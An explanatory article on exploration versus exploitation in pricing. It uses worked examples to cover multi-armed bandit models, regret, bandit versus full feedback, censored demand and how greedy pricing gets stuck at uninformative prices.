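# Exploration and exploitation in pricing: learning from the profit of the prices a seller has tried

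## The pricing problem when demand is unknown

A seller that posts a price learns how many people buy at that price, but not how many would have bought at another. Exploration and exploitation in pricing is the study of how often a seller should charge the price that looks most profitable so far, and how often it should try another to see whether it would be more profitable. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have worked on this question, and most now use a model called the multi-armed bandit, in which someone repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff from the option chosen.

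### Demand, margin and profit

The simplest version of the problem has one seller, one product and a stream of visitors. The seller shows each visitor a posted price, meaning a take-it-or-leave-it price, and the visitor either buys one unit or leaves. That decision depends on the visitor's valuation, the most that he or she would pay. The demand curve D(p) gives the share of visitors who buy at each price p. If the seller counts sales by the week instead of by the visitor, D(p) is the expected quantity sold. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, defines the curve as the probability that a visitor's valuation is at least p, so demand cannot increase as the price rises.

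Each sale earns the margin, which is the price minus the unit cost c. Expected profit per visitor is therefore the margin multiplied by the chance of a sale:

π(p) = (p − c) × D(p)

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) write a competing seller's profit as the same product, except that demand depends on every seller's price. A higher price raises the first factor and usually lowers the second. A seller that knew D(p) could calculate the most profitable price and would have nothing left to learn.

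Suppose that a unit costs the seller $2 and that the seller is considering three prices.

| Price | Margin | Share of visitors who buy | Expected profit per visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $3 | 60% | $1.80 |
| $7 | $5 | 45% | $2.25 |
| $9 | $7 | 30% | $2.10 |

The best of the three prices is $7, although $5 sells more units and $9 earns more on each. The three points lie on the straight line D(p) = 0.975 − 0.075p. If demand also follows that line between the points, the best price is $7.50, at which 41.25% of visitors buy and expected profit is about $2.27 per visitor. At $7 the seller would earn less than two cents less per visitor, so choosing from only three prices loses little profit here.

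The seller, however, knows none of the percentages in the third column. It knows its cost, the prices it has charged, and who bought.

### What ten visitors can show

A seller who tries each price on ten visitors and compares the profits can easily choose the wrong price. On average, 6 of the ten would buy at $5, 4.5 at $7 and 3 at $9, but the seller could easily see six, four and four buyers instead. Measured profit per visitor is then $1.80 at $5, $2.00 at $7 and $2.80 at $9, so the seller concludes that $9 is the best price by a wide margin, although its true average profit is 15 cents per visitor lower than at $7. Most of the error comes from one extra buyer at $9, because each sale at that price adds 70 cents to an average over ten visitors.

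Such mistakes are common. If visitors decide independently, the binomial distribution gives the probability of each outcome of the test. The $7 price comes first about 44% of the time, $9 about 37% and $5 about 14%, and the remaining 5% of tests end in a tie for first. So the test is more likely than not to miss the best price or leave it in a tie.

The seller is trying to detect a difference of 15 cents in average profit per visitor, but each visitor brings in either $7 or nothing at a price of $9, and either $5 or nothing at a price of $7. With ten visitors at each price, the difference between the two measured averages has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about $1.28, more than eight times the 15-cent gap. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of visitors, the seller would need roughly 2,900 visitors at each price to bring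 it down to half the gap.

It could wait for them, but the 2,900 visitors who saw $9 would have brought in about $435 more, in expectation, had they seen $7. According to *Dynamic Online Pricing with Incomplete Information Using Multiarmed Bandit Experiments*, the practical obstacle for pricing managers at online retailers is that an experiment that divides customers evenly among prices can have a high opportunity cost, because it shows many of them a suboptimal price. Rawat adds that a bad price may affect the seller's relationship with the customer, which the profit formula leaves out.

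### Exploitation and exploration

Exploitation means charging the price that looks most profitable on present evidence, and exploration means charging another price to learn from the result. Which term applies to a price depends on the seller's data. For the seller whose test gave six, four and four sales, charging $9 is exploitation and going back to $7 is exploration, even though $7 is the better price. If the test had made $7 look most profitable, the two labels would be swapped.

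A simple two-buyer model in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) shows why a seller that cares only about profit might charge a price that looks less profitable. Two buyers arrive one after the other, and production costs nothing. Each buyer has either a high or a low valuation, say $100 or $52. The probability of a high valuation is the same for both buyers, but the seller doesn't know it and initially considers every value from zero to one equally likely.

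The first buyer is certain to buy at $52 but has only a one-half chance of buying at $100, so charging $100 brings in $50 on average. A seller thinking only of the first buyer therefore charges $52, and collects $104 in total if it charges the second buyer the same price. But because both kinds of buyer accept $52, the seller learns nothing about the second buyer from the first sale.

Now let the seller ask the first buyer for $100. If the buyer accepts, the seller's estimate of the probability of a high valuation rises from one half to two thirds, and asking the second buyer for $100 is worth $66.67 on average. If the first buyer refuses, the estimate drops to one third and the seller charges the second buyer $52. Expected takings over the two sales come to

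$50 + ½ × $66.67 + ½ × $52 ≈ $109.33

The seller gives up $2 on the first buyer and gains $7.33 on the second. The gain requires a second buyer and a price that the seller can change after seeing what the first buyer did. If either were missing, the experiment would lose $2. How much exploration is worthwhile therefore depends on how many visitors are still to come.

### Arms, horizon and regret

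In the bandit model, each option is called an arm. Each candidate price is therefore an arm, and the $5, $7 and $9 prices make a three-armed bandit. The horizon, T, is the number of visitors or periods for which the seller sets a price. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a store that sells an app or a song as a running example. When a new customer arrives, the store offers a price p, and its reward is p if the customer buys and zero otherwise. With a unit cost c, the reward from a sale is p − c.

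In the basic model, each reward from an arm is an independent draw from that arm's fixed probability distribution. For the seller, this means that a visitor offered the $7 price always has a 45% chance of buying, regardless of the day or the prices earlier visitors saw.

To compare ways of pricing, researchers measure regret, the expected profit that the seller loses over the horizon compared with always charging the best fixed price. If p\* is the best price and p₁, p₂, …, p_T are the prices that the seller actually shows, regret is

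R(T) = T × π(p\*) − [π(p₁) + π(p₂) + … + π(p_T)]

Regret is the profit that the best price would earn on average from T visitors, minus the profit that the prices actually shown would earn on average. The formula uses expected profits rather than actual ones, so a seller that charges $9 adds 15 cents to its regret even if the visitor happens to buy.

Suppose a seller with a horizon of 1,000 visitors tries each price on ten of them and then charges the other 970 the price that did best. If the test correctly picks $7, regret is only the cost of the test, which is 10 × $0.45 for the visitors at $5 plus 10 × $0.15 for those at $9, or $6. If the test picks $9, the seller loses a further 970 × $0.15, and regret comes to $151.50. Because regret depends on which visitors happened to buy during the test, most theorems concern expected regret, the average over all possible outcomes. With ties broken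 at random, this plan has an expected regret of about $133, only about $17 less than the $150 regret from charging all 1,000 visitors $9 without testing.

Only someone who knows the demand curve can calculate regret, so an analyst can use it as a measure but a seller cannot look it up in its accounts. How regret grows with the horizon, T, usually matters most. A seller that settles on $9 loses 15 cents on every visitor for as long as it trades, so its regret grows in proportion to T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per visitor shrinks towards zero. Regret also depends on which prices count as available. A seller that always charges $7 has no regret compared with the best of the three listed prices, but over 1,000 visitors its regret is $18.75 compared with charging $7.50, the best price on the straight line.

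### From coin tosses to online shops

Slivkins traces the problem's original motivation to medical trials, rather than pricing, and to work by William Thompson in 1933. A doctor who wants to know which treatment is better must give some patients the one that turns out to be worse. The formulation in general use came from the statistician Herbert Robbins. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) describes two coins of unknown bias and a player who receives $1 for every head. The player wants to maximize the expected total from a given number of tosses and cares about the biases only as a means to that end.

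Robbins then measured how much a player loses per toss, on average, "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs", a loss now called regret. A player who picks a coin at random and keeps to it can lose as much as 50 cents a toss. One who stays with a coin after a head and switches after a tail loses at most 17.2 cents a toss in the long run. This second rule suits coins better than prices, because the coin that lands heads more often is the better coin, while a price may sell more often merely because it is low. A seller that kept its price after each sale and changed it after each refusal would show $5 to more visitors than $7.

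Robbins also found a rule that makes the loss per toss approach zero. The player tosses each coin at fixed times that become increasingly rare, whatever its record, and otherwise tosses the coin with the higher average so far. The forced tosses never stop, so a run of bad luck cannot make the player abandon the better coin permanently, but they become so rare that the loss they cause, averaged over all tosses, approaches zero. The same rule works for any two sources of random rewards with well-defined averages, including two prices.

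Lai and Siegmund (2018), in the memoir *Herbert Robbins*, identify the two-coin problem as the two-armed case of what became the multi-armed bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", gamblers' term for a slot machine, and describes an imagined machine with several arms that pay out at different unknown rates. Robbins had already raised the case in which the choices form a continuous range, giving the intensity of a treatment as an example. Likewise, *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) explains that a seller who can choose any price within an interval faces a continuum-armed bandit.

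In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, the economist Michael Rothschild (1974) applied the bandit problem to selling by treating a firm with unknown demand as a gambler choosing between arms. Loginova and Taylor summarise his result as showing that the firm's best policy is to experiment with its prices, though even then it may not fully learn its demand. Rothschild was asking how markets behave, and sellers at the time had no convenient way to change a price from one customer to the next.

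In 2003, Robert Kleinberg and Frank Thomson Leighton studied a seller with an unlimited supply of some item, such as a song, and a pool of buyers who each want at most one copy. They compared a seller that sets prices one buyer at a time with one that knows enough about the buyers to fix a single good price in advance, and derived bounds on the difference in expected revenue. They considered three cases: all buyers have the same valuation, valuations are independent draws from one distribution, or an adversary chooses them. IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* credits the paper with starting the field of learning from posted prices and clearly connecting posted pricing to the bandit problem.

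Repricing software made it practical to learn by trying prices, because digitalization makes price changes "(practically) costless" (den Boer, 2020, *Dynamic pricing and learning*). A seller can try a price on a few visitors and withdraw it the same day. Sellers also have more demand data to learn from, which *Dynamic Pricing in the Presence of Inventory Considerations*, by Elmaghraby and Keskinocak, lists with the ease of changing prices among the reasons retailers adopted dynamic pricing.

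## What bandit feedback is and what else a seller might see

When changing prices costs little, a seller can run more tests, but each test still shows the profit at only one price. Researchers call this bandit feedback. Real sellers often see somewhat more or less than the term's exact definition covers.

Number the visitors, or the periods, t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write u_t(a) for the profit that the seller would earn in round t by charging price a. This function has a value for every candidate price, but the seller charges only one of them, a_t. Under bandit feedback, the seller's observation f_t is

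f_t = u_t(a_t)

and the seller sees no other value of u_t. Bichler and colleagues define the term with this formula. At the opposite extreme is full feedback, which shows the seller u_t(a) for every price a. Slivkins uses "partial feedback" for cases in which the seller learns something beyond the profit at the chosen price, but not always everything.

In the example of the product that costs $2 and might sell at $5, $7 or $9, a visitor's valuation determines the profit the seller would make from that visitor at each price. The demand curve gives the share of visitors in each range of valuations. For instance, 60% would buy at $5 and 45% at $7, so 15% have a valuation of at least $5 but less than $7.

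| Visitor's valuation | Share of visitors | Profit at $5 | Profit at $7 | Profit at $9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $5 | 40% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $5 to $6.99 | 15% | $3 | $0 | $0 |
| $7 to $8.99 | 15% | $3 | $5 | $0 |
| $9 or more | 30% | $3 | $5 | $7 |

Every visitor belongs to one row. Under full feedback the seller sees all three profits in that row, while under bandit feedback it sees only one. It cannot observe the other two later, because the visitor has left and the next one may belong to a different row.

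The definition of bandit feedback depends only on what the seller observes, not on where the profits come from. A seller can get bandit feedback when visitors are drawn independently from a fixed population, as in the table, or when an opponent picks each round's profits to mislead the seller.

### Full feedback, slopes and menus

For a seller with posted prices, full feedback means learning each visitor's valuation. *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing* (Dai, Lin and Slivkins, 2026) uses full feedback in this sense as a benchmark. An ordinary shop doesn't learn valuations, since at a price of $7, a buyer who would have paid $12 and one who would have paid $7.10 both pay $7.

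Comparing $7 with $9 takes about 2,900 visitors at each price under bandit feedback, but would take only about 880 in total under full feedback, for the same standard error. With full feedback, the seller learns whether each visitor would buy at each price, so the comparison isn't distorted if keener buyers happen to see one price rather than the other. The seller could also charge all 880 visitors whichever price it liked and still learn about both.

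In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the seller's reserve price, whichever is larger. A seller who sees every bid above the reserve can work out what any higher reserve would have earned, but not what a lower one would have. *Algorithmic Chaining and the Role of Partial Feedback in Online Nonparametric Learning* (2017) calls this "one-sided full information" and places it between the bandit and full-information settings.

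Gradient feedback is a different kind of help. It gives the slope of the profit curve at the current price, and so the direction in which to move. The slope of expected profit per visitor, π(p), is

π′(p) = D(p) + (p − c) × D′(p)

The first term is the extra dollar collected from everyone who still buys after a $1 increase, and the second is the margin lost on those who stop buying. With the example's straight demand line, the slope of profit is 37.5 cents per dollar at $5, 7.5 cents at $7 and minus 22.5 cents at $9. A seller who charged $7 and learned the slope would know that a slightly higher price earns more.

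The seller can't get that number from purchases at $7. Profit from a single visitor rises one dollar for each dollar added to the price until the price reaches the visitor's valuation, and then drops to zero. The slope at $7 is therefore 1 for a visitor who buys and 0 for one who doesn't, which averages 45 cents per dollar. The true slope of average profit is 7.5 cents per dollar, because raising the price also drives away buyers, at a rate of 7.5% of visitors per dollar, each worth a $5 margin. The seller can't distinguish those visitors from other buyers while the price stays at $7.

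So a seller has to estimate the slope by comparing sales at several prices. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) design a rule for doing this in *Dynamic Pricing with Adversarially-Censored Demands*. With 10,000 periods, the seller charges random prices for the first 100 to estimate a straight demand line. The seller then estimates the slope of revenue at each price on a grid, charges the price where the slope is closest to zero, allowing for error, and updates the estimates after each sale.

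A seller can also learn more by offering visitors a choice. In the model of Dai and colleagues, each option on a menu gives the buyer the product with some probability for some average payment. The buyer picks the option with the greatest expected surplus, or leaves if every option would bring a loss. Suppose the menu offers the product for certain at $8, or a one-half chance of it for $3.50. A visitor who values the product at v has an expected surplus of v − $8 from the first option and v/2 − $3.50 from the second. The visitor therefore leaves if v is below $7, picks the half chance if v is between $7 and $9, and picks the certain product if v is above $9.

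The seller can therefore tell from the visitor's choice whether the valuation is below $7, between $7 and $9, or at least $9. A single posted price would have separated visitors into only two groups. Expected profit is $2.175 per visitor, the same as from tossing a coin to decide whether to charge $7 or $9.

The seller can give the two prices unequal weight. If it thinks $7 is best, it can offer a 99% chance of the product for $6.93 and the certain product for $7.02. The dividing lines stay at $7 and $9, and expected profit falls only from $2.25 to $2.2485. Dai and colleagues prove that menus of two options are enough to reduce regret to about its level under full feedback. But the result depends on buyers comparing lotteries to the cent. A visitor with a valuation of $10 gains only one cent by taking the certain product, and a real shopper might well pick the other option by mistake or dislike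 the lottery. The probability can also stand for quality, as with a basic and a premium version, if buyers value quality in proportion.

### What one visitor's answer shows

Even without a menu, a seller who sees whether each visitor buys learns something about prices it did not charge. Someone who buys at $7 would have bought at $5, and someone who refuses $7 would have refused $9.

| Price shown | If the visitor buys | If the visitor leaves |
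|---|---|---|
| $5 | $7 and $9 remain unknown | Would also have refused $7 and $9 |
| $7 | Would also have paid $5; $9 remains unknown | Would also have refused $9; $5 remains unknown |
| $9 | Would also have paid $5 and $7 | $5 and $7 remain unknown |

If a visitor buys at $9 or refuses at $5, the seller has full feedback on that visitor, because theseller can work out the profit that each of the three prices would have earned. If the seller charges $7, the profit at one of the other two prices always remains unknown.

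For this reason, Xu and Wang (2021), in *Logarithmic Regret in Feature-based Dynamic Pricing*, place pricing between the bandit and full-information settings. *Towards Agnostic Feature-based Dynamic Pricing* (2022) calls the extra knowledge "half-space information", because the seller learns from each answer what the customer would have done at every price on one side of the price shown. But it also states that pricing "seems at least as hard as bandits".

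The example suggests why the extra knowledge doesn't make pricing easy. Suppose the seller has charged $7 long enough to know that exactly 45% of visitors buy at that price. At $9 no more than 45% would buy, so profit per visitor lies between zero and $3.15. At $5 at least 45% would buy, so profit per visitor lies between $1.35 and $3. Both ranges include the $2.25 that the seller earns at $7, so it still can't tell which price is best.

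Sales at one price can never rule out a higher price, because all the present buyers might accept the increase. They rule out a lower price only if selling to every visitor at that price would still earn less than the current price. Here that excludes prices below $4.25. The seller has to try any price above $4.25 to learn about it.

These inferences can also mislead a careless seller. Suppose it shows $5 to 100 visitors, of whom 60 buy, and $7 to another 100, of whom 45 buy. Those 45 would have bought at $5 too, so the seller might add them to its $5 record and count 105 purchases among the 145 visitors whose answer to $5 it knows. That gives 72% instead of the true 60%. The estimate is too high because it leaves out the 55 visitors who refused $7, whose answer to $5 is unknown but most of whom would have refused.

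Xu and Wang give a similar reason that standard bandit methods have trouble using the extra information. Many of these methods correct for testing some prices more often than others by dividing each observed profit by the probability that the seller would observe it. With bandit feedback, the seller knows this probability because it is the probability of charging that price. But the chance of inferring a visitor's answer to $5 from a sale at $7 or $9 depends on the visitor's hidden valuation.

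Theorists sometimes represent side information as a graph, in which a line between two options means that choosing one also shows the reward of the other. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) explains that a graph with no lines represents a bandit problem and a graph with every line represents full information. Posted pricing has no fixed graph, because what a seller learns about other prices depends on the buyer's response. A sale at $7 shows that the buyer would also have paid $5, while a refusal shows that the buyer would also have refused $9. The book instead treats posted pricing as partial monitoring, a broader class of problems in which the feedback can be any signal that depends on the choice made and the hidden outcome.

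### A day's takings

Many sellers look at daily totals rather than individual visitors. Suppose a shop charges $7 on Monday and makes a profit of $450 from 200 visitors, then charges $9 on Tuesday and makes $504 from 240 visitors. Tuesday's total is higher only because more people came. Profit per visitor is $2.25 at $7 and $2.10 at $9.

The formula for bandit feedback still describes this seller if a round is a day and u_t is the whole day's profit. The total also depends on how many visitors happen to come, and the seller cannot separate this effect from that of the price. The seller can therefore infer less than it could with a visitor count. It can deduce from Monday's profit of $450 and a margin of $5 that it made 90 sales, so it knows that a price of $5 would have earned at least $270 that day. But it cannot set an upper limit without a visitor count, which would have shown that a price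 of $5 could have earned no more than $600.

If the shop changes its price during the day and records only the day's total profit, it has less information than bandit feedback would give, because it doesn't know how much profit it made at each price. A total of $70, for example, could come from 14 sales at $7, from ten at $9, or from seven at $7 and five at $9.

### When stock runs out

A seller who runs out of stock sees how many units it sold, but not how many more it could have sold. Statisticians call such data censored. Xu and colleagues give the example of a concert tour whose venues differ in size. When a show sells out, the organiser doesn't know how many people tried to buy a ticket and failed. Their other example is a shop that sells sweetsops, a tropical fruit that keeps for two to four days. The shop receives however many the farm picked that morning.

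*Optimal Nonparametric Dynamic Pricing with Censored Demand and Adversarial Inventory* (Zhang, Wang and Luo, 2026) studies the same kind of seller but assumes far less about demand. Each period the seller learns how much stock it has, sets a price, and loses any unsold units to spoilage. It sees its sales, which equal demand or stock, whichever is smaller.

Suppose the shop in the running example is such a seller, with 20 visitors a day, of whom exactly 12 would buy at $5, nine at $7 and six at $9. It has already paid for its stock, so it compares prices by revenue. With ten units, it would take in $50 at $5, $63 at $7 and $54 at $9, so $7 is best. With six units, it would sell out at every price and take in $30, $42 and $54, so $9 is best. If it mistook sales for demand on its six-unit days, it would conclude that demand was six units a day at every price.

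This seller has bandit feedback in the strict sense, because it sees the revenue from the price it set. But it can't use the $42 it earned by selling out at $7 to predict what $7 will earn tomorrow with ten units. To predict that, it needs to know about demand, and it couldn't observe all of the demand once it had sold out.

A day's sales still show what the same price would have earned with any smaller stock, but not with a larger one. If the shop had ten units and sold all ten, at least ten people wanted one, so with eight units it would have sold eight.

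Zhang and colleagues base their method on this fact. Expected sales from six units equal the chance that at least one person wants to buy, plus the chance that at least two do, and so on up to six. For each price, the method keeps a running estimate of each of these chances and updates it on every day when stock was high enough to show whether demand reached that number. Days with six units and days with ten therefore both improve the estimate of the chance that at least three people want to buy. They also analyse a simpler method, which learns more slowly because it keeps a separate record for each combination of price and stock level.

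They compared the threshold method with several others, including one that treats sales as demand, in simulations of 10,000 periods. The threshold method had the lowest average regret in 46 of 48 markets. The other two markets satisfied the stricter assumptions of the method by Xu and colleagues, under which a high enough price always leaves some stock unsold, so that sales equal demand.

A stock-out can also hide part of the seller's own profit. *Nonparametric Contextual Pricing and Inventory Learning under Censored Demand* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds a cost for every customer the seller turns away. Suppose the shop sells its six units at $7 and each disappointed customer costs it $1 in lost goodwill. If nine people wanted the product, the day was worth $39, and if 15 did, it was worth $33. The shop records $42 in both cases. The seller doesn't observe u_t(a_t), so it has less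 than bandit feedback.

Han and colleagues show that such a seller can still compare its options. It first calculates a score from sales and leftovers that exceeds true profit by the goodwill cost per customer multiplied by total demand. Average demand depends on the price but not on the stock, so the scores rank stock levels correctly at a given price. Between prices the scores are biased, because average demand is higher at $5 than at $9. The seller corrects for this with a low level of demand, such as the level that demand exceeds on nine days in ten, which it can observe despite sell-outs. If a price change shifts the whole distribution of demand without altering its shape, this low level moves by the same amount as the average, and subtracting the goodwill cost per customer multiplied by this level removes the bias. If higher prices also made demand more erratic, the correction would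 not be exact.

### Offers that buyers never see

On a marketplace such as Amazon or Taobao, the platform decides which sellers' offers appear when someone searches. *Reinforcement Mechanism Design for e-commerce* (Cai, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2018) models a seller's expected sales as the share of searches in which its offer appears multiplied by the share of buyers who would accept its price.

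If the platform shows the $7 offer in half of all searches, 22.5% of searches end in a sale, 27.5% in a refusal and 50% without the buyer having seen the price. Only about 35% of the searches without a sale are refusals. If the seller cannot tell which ones, a sale at $7 still shows that the buyer would have accepted $5, but the absence of a sale no longer shows that the buyer would have refused $9. A count of how often the offer appeared would let the seller estimate the share of buyers who accept it when they see it. The seller would still need to know who saw the offer to tell whether a particular buyer refused it.

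The share of searches may depend on the price, for example if the platform favours cheap offers. A seller who only wants the most profitable price on that platform can treat the price's effects on this share and on buyers' decisions as one demand curve, as long as the platform's rule stays the same. If the rule changes, a price tried earlier may earn a different profit even though buyers have not changed.

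Chance can also limit which tests a seller can run. In *No-regret Bayesian Recommendation to Homogeneous Users*, Feng, Tang and Xu (2022) analyse a video platform that attaches a recommendation label to each video according to its quality. The platform sees how a user responds to the label shown, but not how the user would have responded to another. Because the label depends on the quality of the video that happens to arrive, the platform cannot test a particular label whenever it likes. They call this feedback "limited and probabilistic". A seller with different prices for different kinds of visitor is in a similar position, because it must wait for a newsletter subscriber to arrive before it can learn how subscribers respond to $9.

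### Rivals' prices

Online sellers can often look up what their rivals charge, which helps explain changes in their own sales. If 45% of visitors buy at $7 when a rival charges $8, but only 30% do when the rival charges $6, a seller who ignores the rival will see profit at $7 change for no apparent reason. A seller who records the rival's price can estimate demand separately for the two cases, though with fewer observations in each.

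A seller cannot tell from public prices why a particular visitor did not buy. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives a two-seller example in which a buyer chooses the product with the larger surplus, meaning its value to the buyer minus its price, or neither if both would bring a loss. Suppose both sellers charge $7. One visitor values the first seller's product at $8 and the rival's at $9, and buys from the rival. A second visitor values both at $4 and buys nothing. If the first seller had charged $5, it would have won the first visitor but not the second. In both cases, though, it sees the same thing, a visit without a sale when both prices were $7. The rival's sales records would distinguish the two visitors, but those are private.

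The seller learns more from the rival's price if the products are identical and every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, as in one of the standard models that Bichler and colleagues describe. If the rival charged $6, the seller then knows it would have sold nothing at $7 or $9, but not how many people would have bought at $5. To get full feedback from rivals' prices, the seller would already have to know the demand function, so that it could calculate its profit at every price it might have charged. On a marketplace, it would also need to know the platform's rule for displaying offers. As Cai and colleagues point out, sellers usually don't know that rule, so they couldn't calculate what other prices would have earned even if they saw every competitor's price.

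Hartline and colleagues call bandit feedback the "minimum assumption" about a seller's information. They assume that a seller sees the demand for its own product and knows its cost, so it also knows its profit. Bichler and colleagues argue that real pricing software is "best modeled with bandit feedback" for two reasons. A seller observes one profit figure in the period after it sets a price, and it often knows little or nothing about the demand function or its rivals' strategies, especially on large platforms where buyers have many substitutes.

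This conflicts less with Xu and Wang's view than it seems to, because they describe a different seller. Their seller faces one customer at a time, has no rivals, and knows after each offer whether that customer accepted. A web shop that records the price each visitor saw and whether the visitor bought is similar, and it has more than bandit feedback. A marketplace seller who receives daily sales figures and doesn't know who saw its offer is closer to the seller that Bichler and colleagues describe. The bandit formula is a fair description of what that seller sees, though after a day with several prices or a stock-out it may even overstate what the seller knows.

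## Why always charging the best-looking price can fail for good

In greedy pricing, also called myopic pricing, a seller always charges the price that currently looks most profitable and updates its estimates after each sale or refusal, without deliberately testing other prices. The seller learns only about the price it charges, so greedy pricing can end in incomplete learning, in which the seller settles permanently on a wrong price because the data from that price never reveal the error.

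The ten-visitor test of $5, $7 and $9 could lead to such a failure. Measured profit per visitor was $2.80 at $9 and $2.00 at $7, so a greedy seller charges $9. As more visitors see $9, its measured profit falls towards the true value of $2.10. The true profit at $7 is higher, at $2.25, but the recorded figure stays at $2.00 because the seller has stopped charging that price. The seller never goes back to $7 unless a run of refusals takes the average at $9 below $2.00. A greedy seller finds its overestimates because it keeps charging the prices that look good, but it may never correct an underestimate.

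That seller treats its three prices as unrelated. A greedy seller can also get stuck when it knows something about the shape of demand, so that sales at one price carry information about others. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) shows that this can happen even after the seller has narrowed demand down to two possible curves.

### Two demand curves that cross

In their main example, the seller has no unit cost and can charge anything from $0.50 to $1.50. Demand follows one of two straight lines:

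steep line: D(p) = 1.4 − 0.9p

flat line: D(p) = 0.8 − 0.3p

The seller knows both formulas but not which one is true. The table shows each line's best price, rounded to the cent, and the price where the lines cross.

| Price | Buyers if steep | Profit per visitor if steep | Buyers if flat | Profit per visitor if flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.78 | 70% | 54.4¢ | 57% | 44.1¢ |
| $1.00 | 50% | 50.0¢ | 50% | 50.0¢ |
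| $1.33 | 20% | 26.7¢ | 40% | 53.3¢ |

At $1 half the visitors buy whichever line is true. Harrison and colleagues call such a price uninformative, and Bayes' rule shows why. Let q be the probability that the seller gives to the flat line. After a sale at price p, the new probability is

q × D_flat(p) ÷ [q × D_flat(p) + (1 − q) × D_steep(p)]

After a refusal, the seller uses the same formula, but with the two probabilities of refusing in place of the two probabilities of buying. At $1 all four probabilities are one half, so they cancel and q stays the same.

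Now suppose that q is two thirds. The seller's average of the two lines is 1.0 − 0.5p, so its expected profit is p × (1.0 − 0.5p), which is highest at exactly $1. It charges $1, learns nothing from the visitor's answer, and so charges the next visitor $1 too. It earns an average of 50 cents per visitor indefinitely, although the true best price would earn 54.4 or 53.3 cents, depending on which line is true. The seller sees no sign of a mistake, because half the visitors buy, as it expected.

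### How a greedy seller ends up there

A seller would start with a belief of exactly two thirds only by coincidence, but a greedy seller can drift towards that belief from a different starting point.

A seller that starts with even odds has an average line of 1.1 − 0.6p and a greedy price of about 91.7 cents. At that price, 57.5% of visitors buy if the line is steep and 52.5% if it is flat. A sale slightly favors the steep line and lowers q from 0.500 to 0.477. A refusal raises q to 0.528 and the greedy price to about 92.9 cents, where the two lines are closer together, so the next answer changes q less. A refusal raises q from 0.600 to only 0.611, and from 0.650 to only 0.653. Each of these refusals closes about a sixth of the remaining gap to two thirds, so q can get arbitrarily close to two thirds but cannot pass it.

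Harrison and colleagues prove that this holds generally for two straight lines that cross at a price the greedy seller would charge at some belief. The seller's belief never jumps past the point at which learning stops. If the flat line is true, the seller that started with even odds would need its belief to rise to one, but it can't pass two thirds, so the seller is certain to end up at the uninformative price.

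If the steep line is true, the seller's belief that the line is flat may fall to zero, as it should, or drift up to two thirds. Under Bayes' rule, a seller's belief, averaged over everything it might observe, equals the belief it started with. A belief that starts at one half and must end at either zero or two thirds therefore ends at two thirds with probability three quarters. The flat line is true half the time, and the belief then always ends at two thirds, so the other quarter must come from cases in which the line is steep. The seller thus gets stuck every time the line is flat and half the time when it is steep.

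The loss then grows in proportion to the number of visitors. Harrison and colleagues measure it in units of the expected profit from one visitor at the best price. In 10,000 simulated sales histories, with each line true in half of them, the average loss was 14.5 units after 250 visitors and 27.4 after 500. Over the second 250 visitors, the greedy seller gave up the profit from about one visitor in 19.

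Greedy pricing does not fail for every pair of curves. Their other example uses two S-shaped (logit) demand curves that cross at a price of about 0.95 and have best prices of 0.80 and 3.13. A compromise between prices so far apart would earn little under either curve, so the greedy price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief in the second curve passes 0.54. The seller therefore never charges 0.95, and it learns the true curve quickly, with a total loss that levels off at about four visitors' profit. But the three researchers found a trap more often than not among the curves they tried.

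### Two repairs

Harrison and colleagues propose two changes to the greedy rule. In the first, the seller never charges a price within a chosen distance of the uninformative price. In the second, the seller prices greedily except when its belief is near the one at which learning would stop, where it charges a fixed test price instead. They prove that under either rule the expected loss never exceeds a fixed amount, however many visitors arrive.

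If the two lines always differ by at least some minimum at the price charged, the average probability that the seller gives to the wrong line shrinks exponentially with the number of visitors. The seller's price approaches the best one just as quickly, so the total loss stays finite, as the sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … does. Once the seller is nearly sure which line is right, it no longer needs to give up profit to learn, because sales at either line's best price also help tell the lines apart. At $0.78, for example, the lines differ by 13 percentage points.

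Across 100,000 simulated histories of the straight-line example, a wider ban led to larger average losses over the first ten visitors but much smaller ones later. Losses are again measured in visitors' profit.

| Banned prices | Loss after 10 visitors | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5¢ of $1 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 32.3 | 39.6 |
| Within 20¢ of $1 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 6.9 |

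(Expected loss can't fall over time, so the drop from 7.2 to 6.9 is simulation error.) The rule with a test price did better still. It charged the test price, $0.50, whenever the belief was within 0.3 of two thirds, and lost 4.1 over 2,000 visitors. At the rate in the earlier simulation, the plain greedy rule would have lost about 105.

These results overstate how well a real seller would do, because a real seller rarely knows that demand is one of exactly two curves and so can't calculate where they cross. Harrison and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the ban to a wider range of possible curves. They think the other rule is more promising, because a seller can notice that its estimates have almost stopped responding to sales without knowing where the uninformative price is.

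### Stopping on purpose

The greedy seller gets stuck because it ignores every visitor after the current one. A seller that plans for every future visitor may also stop learning, and may be right to do so. Rothschild showed this for a seller who chooses among a finite number of prices and maximizes discounted profit over an unlimited future. Discounting means that a dollar earned next period counts as δ dollars today, where the discount factor δ is less than one.

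Suppose a seller knows that its present price earns $2.25 a period. It thinks another price has a 10% chance of earning $3.00 and a 90% chance of earning $2.00, and that one period's trial would show which is true. The trial would earn $2.10 on average, so it costs 15 cents. It also has a 10% chance of leading to an extra 75 cents in every later period, which is worth 7.5 cents × δ/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the seller's discount factor. This equals the cost of the trial when δ is two thirds, so a less patient seller should not run the trial. Because it learns nothing new about the other price by not charging it, it should not run the trial in any later period either, and there is a 10% chance that it will forgo 75 cents a period forever.

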